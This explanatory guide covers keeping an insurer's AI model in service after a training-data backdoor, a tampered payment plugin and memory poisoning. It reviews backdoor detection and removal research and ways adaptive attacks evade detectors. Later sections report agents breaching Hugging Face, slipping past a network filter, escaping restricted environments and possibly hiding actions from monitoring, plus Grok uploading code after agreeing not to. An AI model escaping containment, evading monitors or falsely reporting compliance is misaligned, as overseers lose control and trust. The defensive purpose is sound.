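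Changing the prompt first made sense for OpenAI because the fault appeared in ordinary conversations, where staff could see whether the new wording helped. It would be a weak measure against a backdoor, because staff may not know the trigger and so can't tell whether an added instruction has any effect when a user types the trigger. An operator under attack also has to work out when the compromise happened before it can choose a version to restore, while OpenAI already knew which version to use. A rollback as slow as OpenAI's would leave the insurer's suspect adapter answering some of 24,000 questions, so the insurer should stop the adapter's riskiest functions before it starts moving traffic.

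The update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it had liked it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but the company released it anyway. It had no release test for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had combined to cause the problem, including a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

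OpenAI then said it would treat behavioural faults as reasons to block a release, even when it couldn't measure them exactly. It also promised to test for sycophancy, offer users an optional trial phase, give more weight to hands-on testing, and announce small updates along with their known limitations. Most of these changes would not expose a backdoor, because a tester who never types the trigger sees a normal model.

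### Base model or earlier adapter

The insurer has a saved adapter from three months ago and a tested long prompt for the base model. Staff test each candidate on two sets of 1,000 prompts. One set contains past questions about cover, with answers that clerks have checked. The other contains attempts to get something forbidden, such as details of another customer's claim. The results are illustrative.

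| Model | Correct | Passed to a clerk | Wrong | Forbidden requests that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current adapter | 950 | 47 | 3 | 5 |
| Earlier adapter | 920 | 75 | 5 | 60 |
| Base model, longer prompt | 800 | 180 | 20 | 15 |

The poisoned adapter wins both tests, since neither contains the trigger. An operator who chose by test scores alone would keep it.

An average of the two tests would also mislead. Counting correct answers and refused requests equally, the earlier adapter scores 93% and the base model about 89%. That average conceals the fact that the earlier adapter gives in to forbidden requests four times as often. The base model has its own problem. Its 2% of wrong answers is more than three times the 0.6% limit for questions about cover, while the earlier adapter, at 0.5%, is just inside it. (Five errors in 1,000 are compatible with a true rate of slightly over 1%, so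 clerks should go on checking a sample of live answers.)

The insurer can settle the choice by looking at the individual failures. Suppose 52 of the earlier adapter's 60 failures are disclosures of claim details to someone who says he is a relative, a fault that the insurer corrected in the current version. If the insurer cuts off the assistant's access to claim records, those disclosures can't happen. Eight failures remain, and the earlier adapter becomes the better choice on both counts. Customers then have to ask a clerk how their claim is progressing.

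If the insurer couldn't cut that access, it should use the base model and send questions about cover to clerks, since it can't undo a leak of personal data. Either way, staff should first test the earlier adapter on a hundred claim questions containing "brastine". If it approves those claims too, the attacker reached the training data more than three months ago, and the insurer has to look for an older version.

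### Looking for the backdoor

While the earlier adapter serves customers, staff can study a copy of the poisoned one offline to find out whether the 250 conversations installed a backdoor and whether it has other triggers.

The conversations are the best place to look for the trigger. Staff can take every unusual word and phrase from them, add each to a set of ordinary claim questions, and count how often the adapter approves the claim. Hughes and colleagues ran a similar test on their collection of roughly 800 backdoored models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They added the real trigger and about 24,000 random tokens, one at a time, to some 150 prompts, and ranked the additions by how often each set off the bad behaviour. The real trigger stood out wherever the backdoor worked. Three methods that gradually adjust a text to provoke the behaviour never found the trigger. They instead found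 general jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's refusals without any backdoor.

The researchers had put the real trigger on the look-up's list and knew where in the prompt to place it, advantages an operator usually lacks. A full sweep also takes about 3.6 million model calls, but the insurer can use far fewer because it has the attacker's own examples.

Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner doesn't need a list of triggers. It tries to make the model reproduce poisoned examples that it memorized in training, then looks for strings that recur in them. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models poisoned to produce a fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The scanner may miss triggers that vary or depend on context.

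The 250 conversations give the insurer reason to suspect a backdoor, so a clean result is less reassuring than it would be for an operator with no such evidence. Suppose the conversations lead staff to put the chance of a backdoor at 90%. If the scanner misses 12% of backdoors, as in that test, a clean result lowers that chance only to 0.9 × 0.12 / (0.9 × 0.12 + 0.1), or about 52%, so the adapter should stay out of service.

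Khilar's method compares the suspect model's weights with those of the base model, without running the suspect model, and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token. Five clean fine-tunes of the same base are enough to show which differences are normal. An insurer that trains an adapter every three months would need 15 months to collect five, but it could train some for the purpose, since they don't have to perform the same task. The top-ranked word was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. But when Khilar tested attacks designed with knowledge of the method, one evaded it in all 16 models. Another, which trained the model to keep the method's measurement low, evaded it in both designs tested without reducing the attack's success rate. Khilar is an independent researcher who worked alone, with small models and an artificial task, so this evidence isn't enough to clear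 an insurer's adapter.

Other methods find phrases similar to the trigger but not the trigger itself. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model that repeats a hateful sentence when the prompt begins with a marker built around the word "deployment". The method produced "deploy" and "you are now deployed", neither of which set off the backdoor. An investigator could guess the trigger from these phrases, but an automatic test that checked only for the hateful sentence would have detected nothing.

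### Repairing the weights in place

Removing the backdoor from the current adapter would let the insurer keep its newest training, but safety training may not remove it. The classic evidence is *Sleeper Agents* (2024). As Souly and colleagues summarize it, Hubinger and colleagues gave a model from Anthropic's Claude family two kinds of backdoor, and both persisted through standard safety training. They persisted most in larger models and in those that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out that a backdoor's trigger can be as ordinary as the current year in a system prompt, so a model can pass its safety tests and change behaviour later.

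Souly and colleagues found that another backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German, slowly weakened as they continued training the model on clean text. The speed depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the training data, and the victim of an attack may never learn how the attacker mixed them.

Clean fine-tuning, which means further training on sound examples, is the simplest repair, but it has done poorly in recent tests. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) tested it on models that describe images or answer questions about them. On one description task, five of six attacks still succeeded more than 83% of the time. In another case, the repair reduced an attack's success rate to 0.2%, but the model's score on normal work fell from 83.56 to 8.66.

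The same paper introduces OrthoPurify, a method that removes the directions in the model's internal calculations that the backdoor has taken over. It cut attack success to 0% for both models, both tasks and all six attacks, and often improved normal performance. This is the strongest repair result so far, but it comes from the method's inventors, who tested it on models that work with images, so an operator of a text assistant would have to repeat the test before relying on it.

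The embedding model that searches the index can also carry a backdoor, in which case a clean index doesn't help. In *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026), researchers retrained such a model on 27,500 clean samples, in some runs after deleting 30% of its weights. Answers still scored 23 to 30 points lower when the question contained the trigger.

Targeted latent adversarial training has done better. Engineers disturb the model's internal activity to push it towards bad behaviour, and train it to behave well regardless. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that this improved backdoor removal even when the defenders didn't know the trigger, and concludes that it can reduce the risk from defined kinds of attack.

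Knowing where a backdoor shows up in the weights is of limited use for repair. After Khilar reset every weight in which the detection method had found traces of the trigger, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time.

Unlike most of these defenders, the insurer has the advantage of holding the poisoned examples. Machine unlearning, which is meant for this situation, adjusts a trained model to behave as though it had never seen certain data, using a fraction of the computation needed to retrain it. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) gave eight such methods every poisoned example and up to 10% of the original training computation. None consistently matched a model retrained without the poison.

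In one test, 750 poisoned images cut an image classifier's overall accuracy to about 82%. Continued training on the clean images raised it to 88%, close to the 89% from retraining. The same method usually failed against attacks that targeted particular inputs, although the model did well on other inputs. A method that reverses the training steps for the poisoned images reduced the classifier to random guessing.

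Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations, which they checked on simpler models. Poisoned examples move the weights further than ordinary examples do, so undoing them takes more steps than the budget allows. They also move the weights nearly at right angles to the direction clean examples do, so training on clean data hardly reverses the change. The largest language model they tested had only 355 million parameters. Larger models may respond differently, but an operator can't assume they will be easier to repair.

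### Retraining from checked data

Retraining starts again from the base model, so nothing from the poisoned adapter carries over, but it works only if the new training data is clean. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports that when an attacker had manipulated 1% of the data, removing 80% of the manipulated examples was not enough. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) explains that the unidentified poisoned examples put the trigger into the new model too.

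Unlearning can beat retraining when staff have identified only some of the poisoned data. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports that a method called selective synaptic dampening removed one simple backdoor when the defenders had identified just 10% of the manipulated data. The method weakens the weights that matter much more to the known bad examples than to the rest of the data. Schoepf and Foster refined it and cut the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. But the original method was among the eight that failed in tests by Pawelczyk and colleagues. The studies used different attacks and models, and *MUBox* (2025), a comparison on image classifiers, found that success depends heavily on the type of poisoning. An operator could try the method on a spare copy of the model, but would have trouble proving that it had worked.

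The insurer can deal with unidentified poison more easily by leaving out all 3,000 conversations from the partner. This removes every poisoned conversation that came by that route, including any with a trigger that staff haven't noticed. If staff removed only the ones they recognised, they might miss 50 of the 250, and nobody knows whether 50 would be enough to poison the replacement model.

That leaves 47,000 conversations. At a minute each, ten clerks would need about 78 hours to read them. If 44,000 were already in the earlier adapter's training set, and the insurer saved a signed copy of that set three months ago, software can confirm within minutes that they haven't changed. The clerks then read only the remaining 3,000, which takes five hours. These are the newest conversations, and some are from the nine days of the attack, so staff should also search them for the false garage's details,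 as with the document changes.

Training might take another day, and testing longer. The insurer runs the new adapter through the same two tests as the substitutes, tests it on a third set of prompts containing "brastine" and its near-variants, and then returns it to service in stages. The new adapter will contain less information about repairs than the poisoned one did, because the insurer threw away about 2,750 honest hotline conversations along with the 250 poisoned ones. Clerks could later read the discarded conversations and add the good ones to the next quarter's training data. By then, the insurer should know how the attacker got into the partner's systems.

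## Serving while a compromised plugin or agent memory is repaired

The claims plugin has paid nobody since the first hour, when the duty manager revoked its payment credential as a precaution. Clerks have now compared the past nine days' payments with the claim files and found 14 cases in which the model supplied an honest garage's account number but the plugin sent the money to a different account. The attacker had altered the plugin's code through the connection that the plugin's server uses to receive the partner's invoices. The plugin normally makes 40 payments an hour, averaging 900 euros each. All these figures are illustrative.

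Without the credential, the altered plugin can't pay anyone, but it can still read claim files, return text to the model and pass results to other programs.

### Shutting the plugin down

A full shutdown has six steps:

1. Block calls at the server, including the plugin's own calls to the bank and the claims database.
2. Revoke every token and key that the plugin could have read.
3. Hold tasks in progress, including queued payments and automatic retries.
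4. Remove the plugin from the model's context, which is the text the model reads before each answer.
5. Check the other tools that read the plugin's output.
6. Offer customers a narrower substitute.

The block comes first because it stops every caller at once. It has to cover calls both to and from the plugin, since an altered plugin can query the claims database without waiting for the model to call it.

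Revoking tokens is slower. A token is a string that a program presents instead of a password. Many plugins hold an access token, which may last an hour, and a refresh token, which they exchange for new access tokens. If staff revoke only the access token, anyone who has copied the refresh token can use it to get a new one. Some services also accept a revoked access token until it expires, because they check its signature without checking with the issuer. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises replacing every key a suspect plugin could have accessed, which may be many more than it used, and then watching for misuse.

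The insurer should revoke the old keys immediately but issue new ones only to a rebuilt server. Microsoft (2026) investigated an intrusion into RAGFlow, software that processes documents and runs retrieval. The attackers had added code that copied each model supplier's key when someone entered it in the settings. They had also changed the start-up files so the code could load again after a restart. An operator who responded by entering new keys on that server would have given those to the attackers too.

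Next, engineers pause the payment queue and save a copy of it. If they left it running, the software would keep retrying the blocked payments and send them all when someone lifted the block. Each held payment also needs a fresh check before release, because the attacker may have chosen its account number.

The fourth step removes the tools' description as well as the tools. An MCP server describes its own tools, and the software puts that description in the model's context. An attacker who controls the server can add instructions to the description, such as a request to include the customer's bank details in every call. Blocking the server leaves the description in open conversations, so the insurer ends those conversations. It then replaces the description with its own notice that payments are unavailable and a clerk will handle them.

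The insurer's inventory lists two other programs that read the plugin's results. One emails customers to confirm that their garage has been paid, and 14 customers have received this email. The other keeps the accounts, which now show those 14 bills as settled. Staff pause the emails and mark the entries as disputed. They also search the assistant's saved notes, since the model may have recorded the same false results there.

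### Why hiding the button or instructing the model is not enough

Removing the "pay my claim" button from the chat page changes only what customers see. The server behind the button still accepts calls from the model, scheduled jobs and anyone with a valid token.

Instructions to the model have a similar limit, because they affect only what the model does. Hackaday reports that Cereblab found xAI's Grok coding agent uploading users' entire codebases to xAI's servers. When told never to upload a file, the agent replied "OK" and began uploading anyway. Turning off the option to share code for improving the model didn't stop the upload either, which required a separate software setting. The program around the model probably handled the upload, in which case the model could not have prevented it.

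An attacker may not need to go through the model. *CVE-2026-59726 Detail*, in the National Vulnerability Database, describes such a flaw in Ruflo, an open-source platform for running groups of AI agents. Before version 3.16.3, Ruflo's default installation left its MCP bridge, the program that passes calls to tools, open to the network without a login. Callahan, writing for the news site Forkast, counts 233 tools behind the bridge. Anyone who could reach it could run commands on it directly, so no system prompt could have protected those tools.

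### Payments caught halfway

Suppose 30 payments were in progress when the manager revoked the credential. Staff have to sort them by how far each one got.

| State of the payment | Number | What staff do |
|---|---|---|
| The model has requested it, but the plugin hasn't sent it | 12 | Cancel it and start again from the claim file |
| The plugin has sent it, but the bank hasn't replied | 6 | Look it up at the bank before doing anything else |
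| The bank has accepted it, but the money hasn't moved | 9 | Check the account and ask the bank to cancel if it is wrong |
| The money has moved, but the claim still shows as unpaid | 3 | Check the account, then mark the claim as paid or report a theft |

The six payments without a reply are the easiest to get wrong, because a missing reply doesn't mean the payment failed. If four of the six went through and a clerk sends all six again, the insurer pays 3,600 euros twice.

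Payment systems often guard against duplicate payments with an idempotency key, a unique reference attached to each request. If a second request has the same reference, the bank doesn't pay again. This fails when a clerk makes the payment by hand, because the new payment gets a new reference. It may also fail if the attacker changed how the plugin assigns references. Staff should therefore rely on the bank's records rather than the plugin's log.

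Some bookkeeping should continue during the shutdown. If money has already left the account, recording it does no further harm, and failing to record it could lead to a second payment. A clerk can make the entry directly in the accounts. The general rule for an interrupted task is to finish recording what has happened but not to start anything new.

Money that has reached the wrong account is hard to recover. An instant euro transfer arrives within ten seconds, and the sender can't cancel it afterwards. The insurer can ask the receiving bank to return the 12,600 euros from the 14 stolen payments, but the attacker has had up to nine days to move it. The insurer still owes the honest garages their money.

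Other actions can't be undone at all. An email stays in the recipient's inbox, and a thief who has read a medical report still knows what it says. The best protection is to delay such actions. If the insurer had held any payment for a day when the account number differed from the garage's previous one, clerks could have stopped some of the 14 thefts. The check would have to run outside the plugin, on the account number that reaches the bank, because the model had supplied the right one.

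### What models do when a tool is missing

Once the plugin is gone, the model may behave as if it were still there. *The Reasoning Trap* (October 2025) examined this problem with a benchmark that measures how often a model invents a tool or misuses one instead of reporting that it can't do the task. Each task needs a tool, but the model has either no tools or only unsuitable ones.

The researchers then trained models to reason better, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. As performance improved, what they call tool hallucination increased. It increased even when they trained models on tasks without tools, such as mathematics, and also when they switched a model from answering directly to thinking step by step. Prompting and further training reduced the problem but made the models less useful. The tests used open models much smaller than the best commercial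 ones, so they don't establish how often a current supplier's model would hallucinate tools. The insurer still has reason to repeat its missing-plugin drill whenever it changes models or turns on a reasoning mode.

Iannillo and colleagues found a 6% rate of unsupported answers in runs with faults. If 40 customers an hour asked the insurer's assistant for a payment and it invented confirmations at that rate, about 58 people a day would believe their garage had been paid and stop asking. The insurer's own rate could be much higher or lower, because the 6% comes from different tasks and some of those unsupported answers were correct.

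The notice in the model's context should reduce these errors, but a check outside the model is more dependable. Before the service sends any reply that mentions a completed payment, software can look for a matching entry in the bank's records. If there is none, the software replaces the reply with a standard message that payments are unavailable. It will miss some unusually worded mentions of payment, so staff should also read a sample of replies to payment requests.

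### Offering a narrower substitute

The insurer has three ways to restore part of what the plugin did.

The insurer could start with read-only access, so that customers can check the status of their claims. The altered plugin can't provide this safely even if engineers remove its ability to make payments, because it could still copy the files it reads or return false information. The insurer needs a small new program on a clean server, with a credential that only permits lookups.

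The earlier adapter now answers customers, but the insurer can't trust it to keep claim details private. The new program must therefore check the customer's login itself and fetch only that customer's claim, so that the model never receives other customers' files and can't disclose them.

With the second substitute, the assistant collects the details and fills in the payment form, and a clerk checks it and sends the money. At 40 payments an hour, the insurer has 960 forms a day to check. If each check takes four minutes, that is 64 hours of work, or eight clerks on eight-hour shifts. Preparing each payment from scratch might take ten minutes, which would require 20 clerks.

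Clerks who approve hundreds of correct drafts may stop reading them closely. The form should take the account number from the insurer's own checked records, and the software should reject any draft that names another account. This lets clerks focus on questions that need judgement, such as whether the repair matches the damage. Clerks still need to approve every payment, because the harm limit for payments is too low to verify by sampling.

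Finally, the insurer could go back to an older version of the plugin and pin it, so that the software runs that exact version and ignores updates. This option restores the most convenience but carries the most risk, because the older version may contain the flaw that let the attacker in. For example, returning a compromised Ruflo installation to a release before 3.16.3 would reopen the bridge to everyone. Pinning also requires a copy of the code. If the plugin runs on a supplier's servers, the operator has to accept the supplier's version.

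While the server's weakness remains unexplained, drafts are the best choice for payments. The read-only program can run alongside them.

### How widely to cut

The insurer knows which plugin the attacker altered. The number of other connections affected is often less clear, as Salesloft's customers found in 2025. Salesloft's software for sales teams includes Drift, a chat agent for company websites that could connect to a customer's Salesforce database.

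Between 8 and 18 August 2025, attackers used stolen tokens for the Drift chat agent to export data from the Salesforce accounts of hundreds of companies, and searched the data for passwords and cloud keys. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens for Salesforce, and Salesforce removed the app from its marketplace, but the chat agent stayed online.

That turned out to be too narrow. On 28 August, Google reported that the attackers had also taken tokens for Drift's email integration and used them to read a few Google Workspace accounts. Google advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised, and disabled the integration with Workspace. Salesforce disabled its connections to all Salesloft products. Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September, 16 days after the first revocation, while its main sales platform kept running. Salesforce reconnected that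 platform on 7 September but left Drift disconnected.

Drift held tokens for other services as well as Salesforce, and the companies had no evidence that the thief had taken only the Salesforce tokens. Revoking those first was sensible because the known thefts had occurred in Salesforce, but the companies could have revoked all of Drift's tokens on 20 August and restored each connection as they cleared it. Customers would have lost some integrations for longer, but they lost them a week or two later anyway.

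In May 2025, Asana, which makes project-management software, launched an MCP server that let customers connect AI tools to their projects. On 4 June it discovered a bug, not an attack, that could show one organization's data to users from another. About 1,000 customers were potentially affected. Asana took the MCP server offline and kept the rest of its service running. For almost two weeks, customers couldn't use AI tools on their projects through that server, but they could still open the projects as usual. When the server returned on 17 June, customers had to reconnect to it themselves.

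A gateway is much harder to isolate because it connects to everything. In one intrusion Microsoft described, attackers broke into a LiteLLM gateway that was open to the internet. They probably combined a flaw that let logged-in users run commands with another that let attackers skip the login. Their program first read the gateway's settings and copied the model suppliers' keys, the gateway's master key, and the address and password of its database. It then used the database password to copy the virtual keys, which the gateway issues to applications in place of the suppliers' keys. The attackers also mined cryptocurrency on the machine and added a login key so they could return.

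After such an attack, staff have to revoke the gateway's keys at each supplier, which interrupts every application that uses them. Switching the gateway off isn't enough, because a stolen key works from any computer. Moving to the gateway's second supplier doesn't help either, because both routes share the compromised gateway and the attacker may hold both suppliers' keys.

The insurer can then connect its assistant directly to one supplier, using a new key on a machine that the gateway never controlled. The assistant would run without the gateway's central logs, spending limits and automatic switching between suppliers, which is reasonable for a few weeks. Staff should set a spending limit with the supplier, because nothing else would cap the charges from a runaway program or another thief. The insurer has to rebuild the gateway and replace every virtual key before using it again.

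### OpenAI's pause on tools

In 2026 OpenAI cut off its own models' access to tools because the models had got past the limits it had set, not because an intruder had altered a component.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI first responded by pausing its most advanced models in research clusters wherever a job could run code or use a tool to reach the internet, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It later opened a more limited and secure route for running code, and assessed each job before letting it resume. An operator can restore a compromised plugin's functions in much the same way.

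In a second incident, on 20 September, an agent in a training run had to find information using a stored copy of the web. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports that the search tool returned irrelevant results, and the agent found a gap in the network filter that let it reach a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, then decided to "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. (Inference means running a trained model to get output.) The company said the pause would last until it had confirmed the fix and tested the system further by attacking it.

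OpenAI took too long to stop the original run. Its monitoring detected the behaviour and a reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run continued for about two and a half hours until someone shut it down by hand, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. OpenAI said the run had failed to stop automatically, which caused confusion about whether it should have stopped. In two and a half hours, the insurer's plugin would pay 100 claims.

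OpenAI resumed training and internal inference on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack the restricted environments. The agents escaped from some of them, moved between systems and reached the internet, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they had used. It also barred internet access when training resumed, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

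The repairs have less outside confirmation. During a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that evaluate AI safety, had found other flaws, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times notes that they had not verified this.

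OpenAI has since introduced a central way to stop research jobs. Each job has an identifier, and the software that runs the model checks with a service called Control Room before producing output. Once someone orders a job to stop, the software starts refusing that job's requests within 35 seconds. The delay occurs because the software briefly stores recent permissions to cope with the volume of checks. At the insurer's rate, fewer than one payment would go out in that time. OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that output also stops if the service goes down.

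The stopped job may keep running without new model output, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. The design is therefore a poor match for an altered plugin, which can act without a model. The insurer would need a similar check where the plugin connects to the bank. CIOL adds that OpenAI has not disclosed independent test results.

These measures apply to research settings, which OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* says differ from those in which customers use released models. OpenAI delayed one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to meet its safety criteria, but released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol for professional use on 17 November, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). The pause is therefore better evidence about how to stop and restart tool use than about how customers manage without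 it.

### Why a patch leaves altered memory in place

The insurer can replace its altered plugin with clean code, but that does not remove anything the plugin caused the assistant to remember. For example, a flaw in Ruflo, CVE-2026-59726, let an attacker who reached the open bridge read the model suppliers' keys and write to the store of learned patterns that agents consult in later work.

Noma Security found the flaw and disclosed it on 30 June 2026, and Ruflo released a fix within 24 hours, according to SC Media's *Maximum severity vulnerability in Ruflo AI platform allows memory tampering*. The fix closes the bridge to strangers but doesn't check what they may already have written, and the software has no simple way to tell a planted pattern from a genuine one. SC Media relays advice to replace the suppliers' keys, audit the memory for tampering, and rebuild the containers (the packages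 in which the software runs) from a clean image. Rebuilding may not clean the memory, because operators usually store it outside the container so that it survives updates.

A Ruflo user's memory may not have been poisoned. The US cybersecurity agency CISA listed no known exploitation in its 9 July assessment, which is included in MITRE's *CVE-2026-59726* (2026), but it judged that attackers could automate the attack. An operator can reasonably keep its memory if its network records show that no outsider ever reached the bridge. Without such records, it has to treat the memory as suspect for the whole time that the bridge was open.

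### Wiping, restoring or filtering memory

The insurer's assistant has 90,000 saved notes about 30,000 customers and normally adds 1,500 a day (again, illustrative figures). Some of the recent notes name the attacker's garage. The assistant has not read or written any notes since the first hour.

Before choosing a repair, staff need to finish removing false information from the index and the plugin. Otherwise the assistant could read the same listing and write the same note again.

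Searching for the garage's name finds the obvious notes but would miss a planted note that says a customer's claims need no photographs. Reading every note would find more, but at 20 seconds each it would take 500 hours, or more than six working days for ten clerks. In the meantime, the insurer has three options.

| Option | Notes available | What customers lose | What an attacker may keep |
|---|---|---|---|
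| Wipe the memory | None | Everything the assistant remembered about them | Nothing in the memory |
| Restore the ten-day-old copy | 75,000 | Notes from the past ten days, including those on new claims | Notes planted before the copy |
| Read only notes of known origin | 62,000 | Notes whose source is missing or suspect | False notes from a trusted source |

Wiping the assistant's notes is quick and easy to verify, but customers then have to repeat the information that was in them. If each of the 30,000 customers spends two minutes doing so, that adds up to 1,000 hours. Wiping could also put some customers in danger. A customer may have asked the insurer never to write to her old address because a violent former partner lives there, and the notes may be the only record of that request. Before wiping the notes, staff should search for such requests, confirm them with the customer and move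 them to her main file.

Restoring the old copy keeps more notes, but it loses the ones customers are most likely to need, because those concern claims still in progress. Restoring the copy can also bring back notes that customers have since asked the insurer to delete. The insurer should keep a separate list of deletions and apply it to the copy before the assistant reads it.

The third option depends on source labels that the insurer began saving before the attack. In this example, 40,000 notes came from the claims system, 22,000 from customers' messages, and 8,000 from retrieved documents or plugin results. Another 20,000 have no recorded source. The assistant reads only the notes from the claims system and customers' messages.

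Those labels have to describe where the information came from. The label "written by the assistant" wouldn't distinguish malicious notes from legitimate ones, because the assistant writes both in an attack such as MINJA. A note based on several sources should carry the label of the least trusted one. For example, if the model combines a claim file with a partner's listing, the note counts as partner information.

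The assistant may use a customer's messages only when talking to that customer, and never as grounds for a payment. This limit keeps a dishonest customer from influencing other people's claims.

Labels are weaker protection if the attacker can write directly to the memory, as in Ruflo, because he can forge the label along with the note. A signature helps only if the key is on a machine he didn't reach. After this kind of attack, it is safer to restore a copy of the memory from before the exposure. If the system was exposed from the day the operator installed it, no such copy exists, and only wiping the memory removes everything the attacker might have planted.

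The attacker reached the plugin's server but not the memory database or the signing key, so the insurer can combine two methods. It restores the ten-day-old copy, applies the later deletions, and leaves out anything that came from the partner or the plugin. It then adds the notes from the past ten days that came from the claims system or from customers' messages. If 11,000 of the 15,000 recent notes qualify, and 5,000 notes in the old copy came from the partner or the plugin, the assistant can read up to 81,000 notes, including most of those on current claims.

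That total includes the old notes without a recorded source, which the strict filter would exclude. Keeping them is risky because the attacker may have acted before the ninth day back. The adapter's training data supports that date as the start of the attack only if the earlier adapter passed its test with "brastine". Until clerks have checked a sample, the assistant can use these notes to avoid repeating questions to customers, but not to decide what their policies cover.

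## What users and staff should see during reduced service

The customer with the dented car has been using a weaker assistant since the first hour, and the chat page has shown no notice of this. She may be waiting for a payment that the plugin can no longer send, or planning to take her car to the garage the assistant named last week.

### Writing the notice

She needs to know which functions are missing, how current the information is, which answers to check, where to get help and when the next update will come. The insurer could post this on the afternoon of the ninth day (the dates are invented):

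> Tuesday 3 March, 2 p.m. We have found a security problem affecting our online assistant and switched off some of its functions while we repair it. We apologize to everyone affected. The assistant can't pay claims, so our staff are paying them, which may take up to two days longer. It can name only garages on a list that our staff checked on 27 February. If it has given you the name of a garage since 1 February, call us before you take your car there or pay a bill. Its answers about cover use today's policy wordings. Before you rely on a limit or a deadline, follow the link in the answer and check your policy. For help, call the number on your insurance card. We will post the next update here on Wednesday at 10 a.m.

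A poor notice would read:

> Our assistant has a minor technical problem and may make mistakes. No customer data has been affected. We are sorry for any inconvenience.

Customers who read the second notice won't know what to do differently, and the insurer may have to withdraw two of the notice's statements. *Public communications for cyber security incidents*, a guide from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, says organizations should not describe an attack as a minor glitch, or announce that no data has been breached before the investigation ends. On the ninth day, nobody at the insurer knows what the attacker has read.

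The better notice gives no new phone number or email address. NCSC New Zealand warns that people who have heard about an incident distrust unfamiliar addresses, and a criminal could copy the notice and insert their own number. The notice also doesn't mention the partner, because blaming a supplier in public makes an organization look defensive.

Nobody should have to write the notice from scratch during the first hour of an incident. The British NCSC's *Guidance on effective communications in a cyber incident* recommends pre-approved templates. The insurer could write one for each entry in its list of degraded modes, with gaps for the dates, so that the person who orders a mode can also post its notice. The page's own software, not the model, should display the text.

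### Banners, labels, refusals and status codes

A banner above the chat window can show one line, such as "Payments are off and some garages are missing", and link to the full notice, which is too long to display there. Banners suit conditions that apply to the whole conversation.

When conditions differ from one answer to the next, the insurer needs to label only the affected answers, because a label on every answer would make the important ones easy to miss. For example, if the assistant takes policy terms from the current index and garage opening hours from the ten-day-old copy, the opening hours need a label with the date of the copy, and the policy terms need a link to the clause.

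If a function is off, the customer should get a refusal that gives the reason and the next step: "I can't pay claims at the moment. Call the number on your insurance card and a clerk will help you." Software can send this text without relying on the model to refuse.

Programs that use the assistant also need a status they can read. A broker's website might pass questions to the insurer's assistant and display only the text of the reply, so the broker's customers would never see the banner. Web servers return the standard code 503 when a service is temporarily unavailable, but an assistant in a degraded mode still answers, so it returns the code for success. Each reply should include separate fields for the mode, the functions that are off, the date of the documents and the time of the next update. The broker's software can then hide its "pay my claim" button and avoid storing old opening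 hours as current ones.

### Whether people act on warnings

Recent experiments give little support to general warnings. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 medical students three ambiguous cases. After each student chose a diagnosis, the researchers presented an argument for the other diagnosis and attributed it to ChatGPT. Students changed their diagnosis 15.3% of the time without a warning and 15.9% of the time with a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes. However, these students took less advice than people usually do in such experiments, which left little for the warning to reduce.

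A warning can lower people's trust in a chatbot without reliably reducing its influence on them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. A permanent banner saying only that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. A more specific banner, warning that it might agree with users even when they were wrong, lowered moral trust in the chatbot by 0.18 standard deviations and trust in its performance by 0.11. But it didn't reliably make people less sure that they were in the right, or more willing to repair the relationship, though the results don't rule out an effect of up to about 0.2 standard deviations. People may also find it easier to doubt factual information, such as a garage listing, than a compliment, so a warning about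 factual errors might have more effect.

Even when warnings work, they can also discourage people from relying on good answers. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested 400 people on questions from a law school entrance exam and on estimating the number of beans in a jar. Participants answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. A fixed disclaimer helped them tell good advice from bad on the exam questions but not on the jars. The three measures in the study generally reduced reliance on both correct and wrong advice.

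More detailed uncertainty labels can backfire. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested 192 people on eight hard medical questions with AI answers, half of which were wrong. Participants without labels agreed with the AI 67% of the time. Highlighting the words that the model was unsure of raised this to 73%. Labelling the uncertainty of each reasoning step reduced the chance that a participant opened a source link from 56% to 32%, perhaps because the labels made the answers seem already checked. None of the labels improved accuracy. Explaining the uncertainty may not help much either. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), explanations had no detectable effect on participants' confidence or their reported reliance on the AI.

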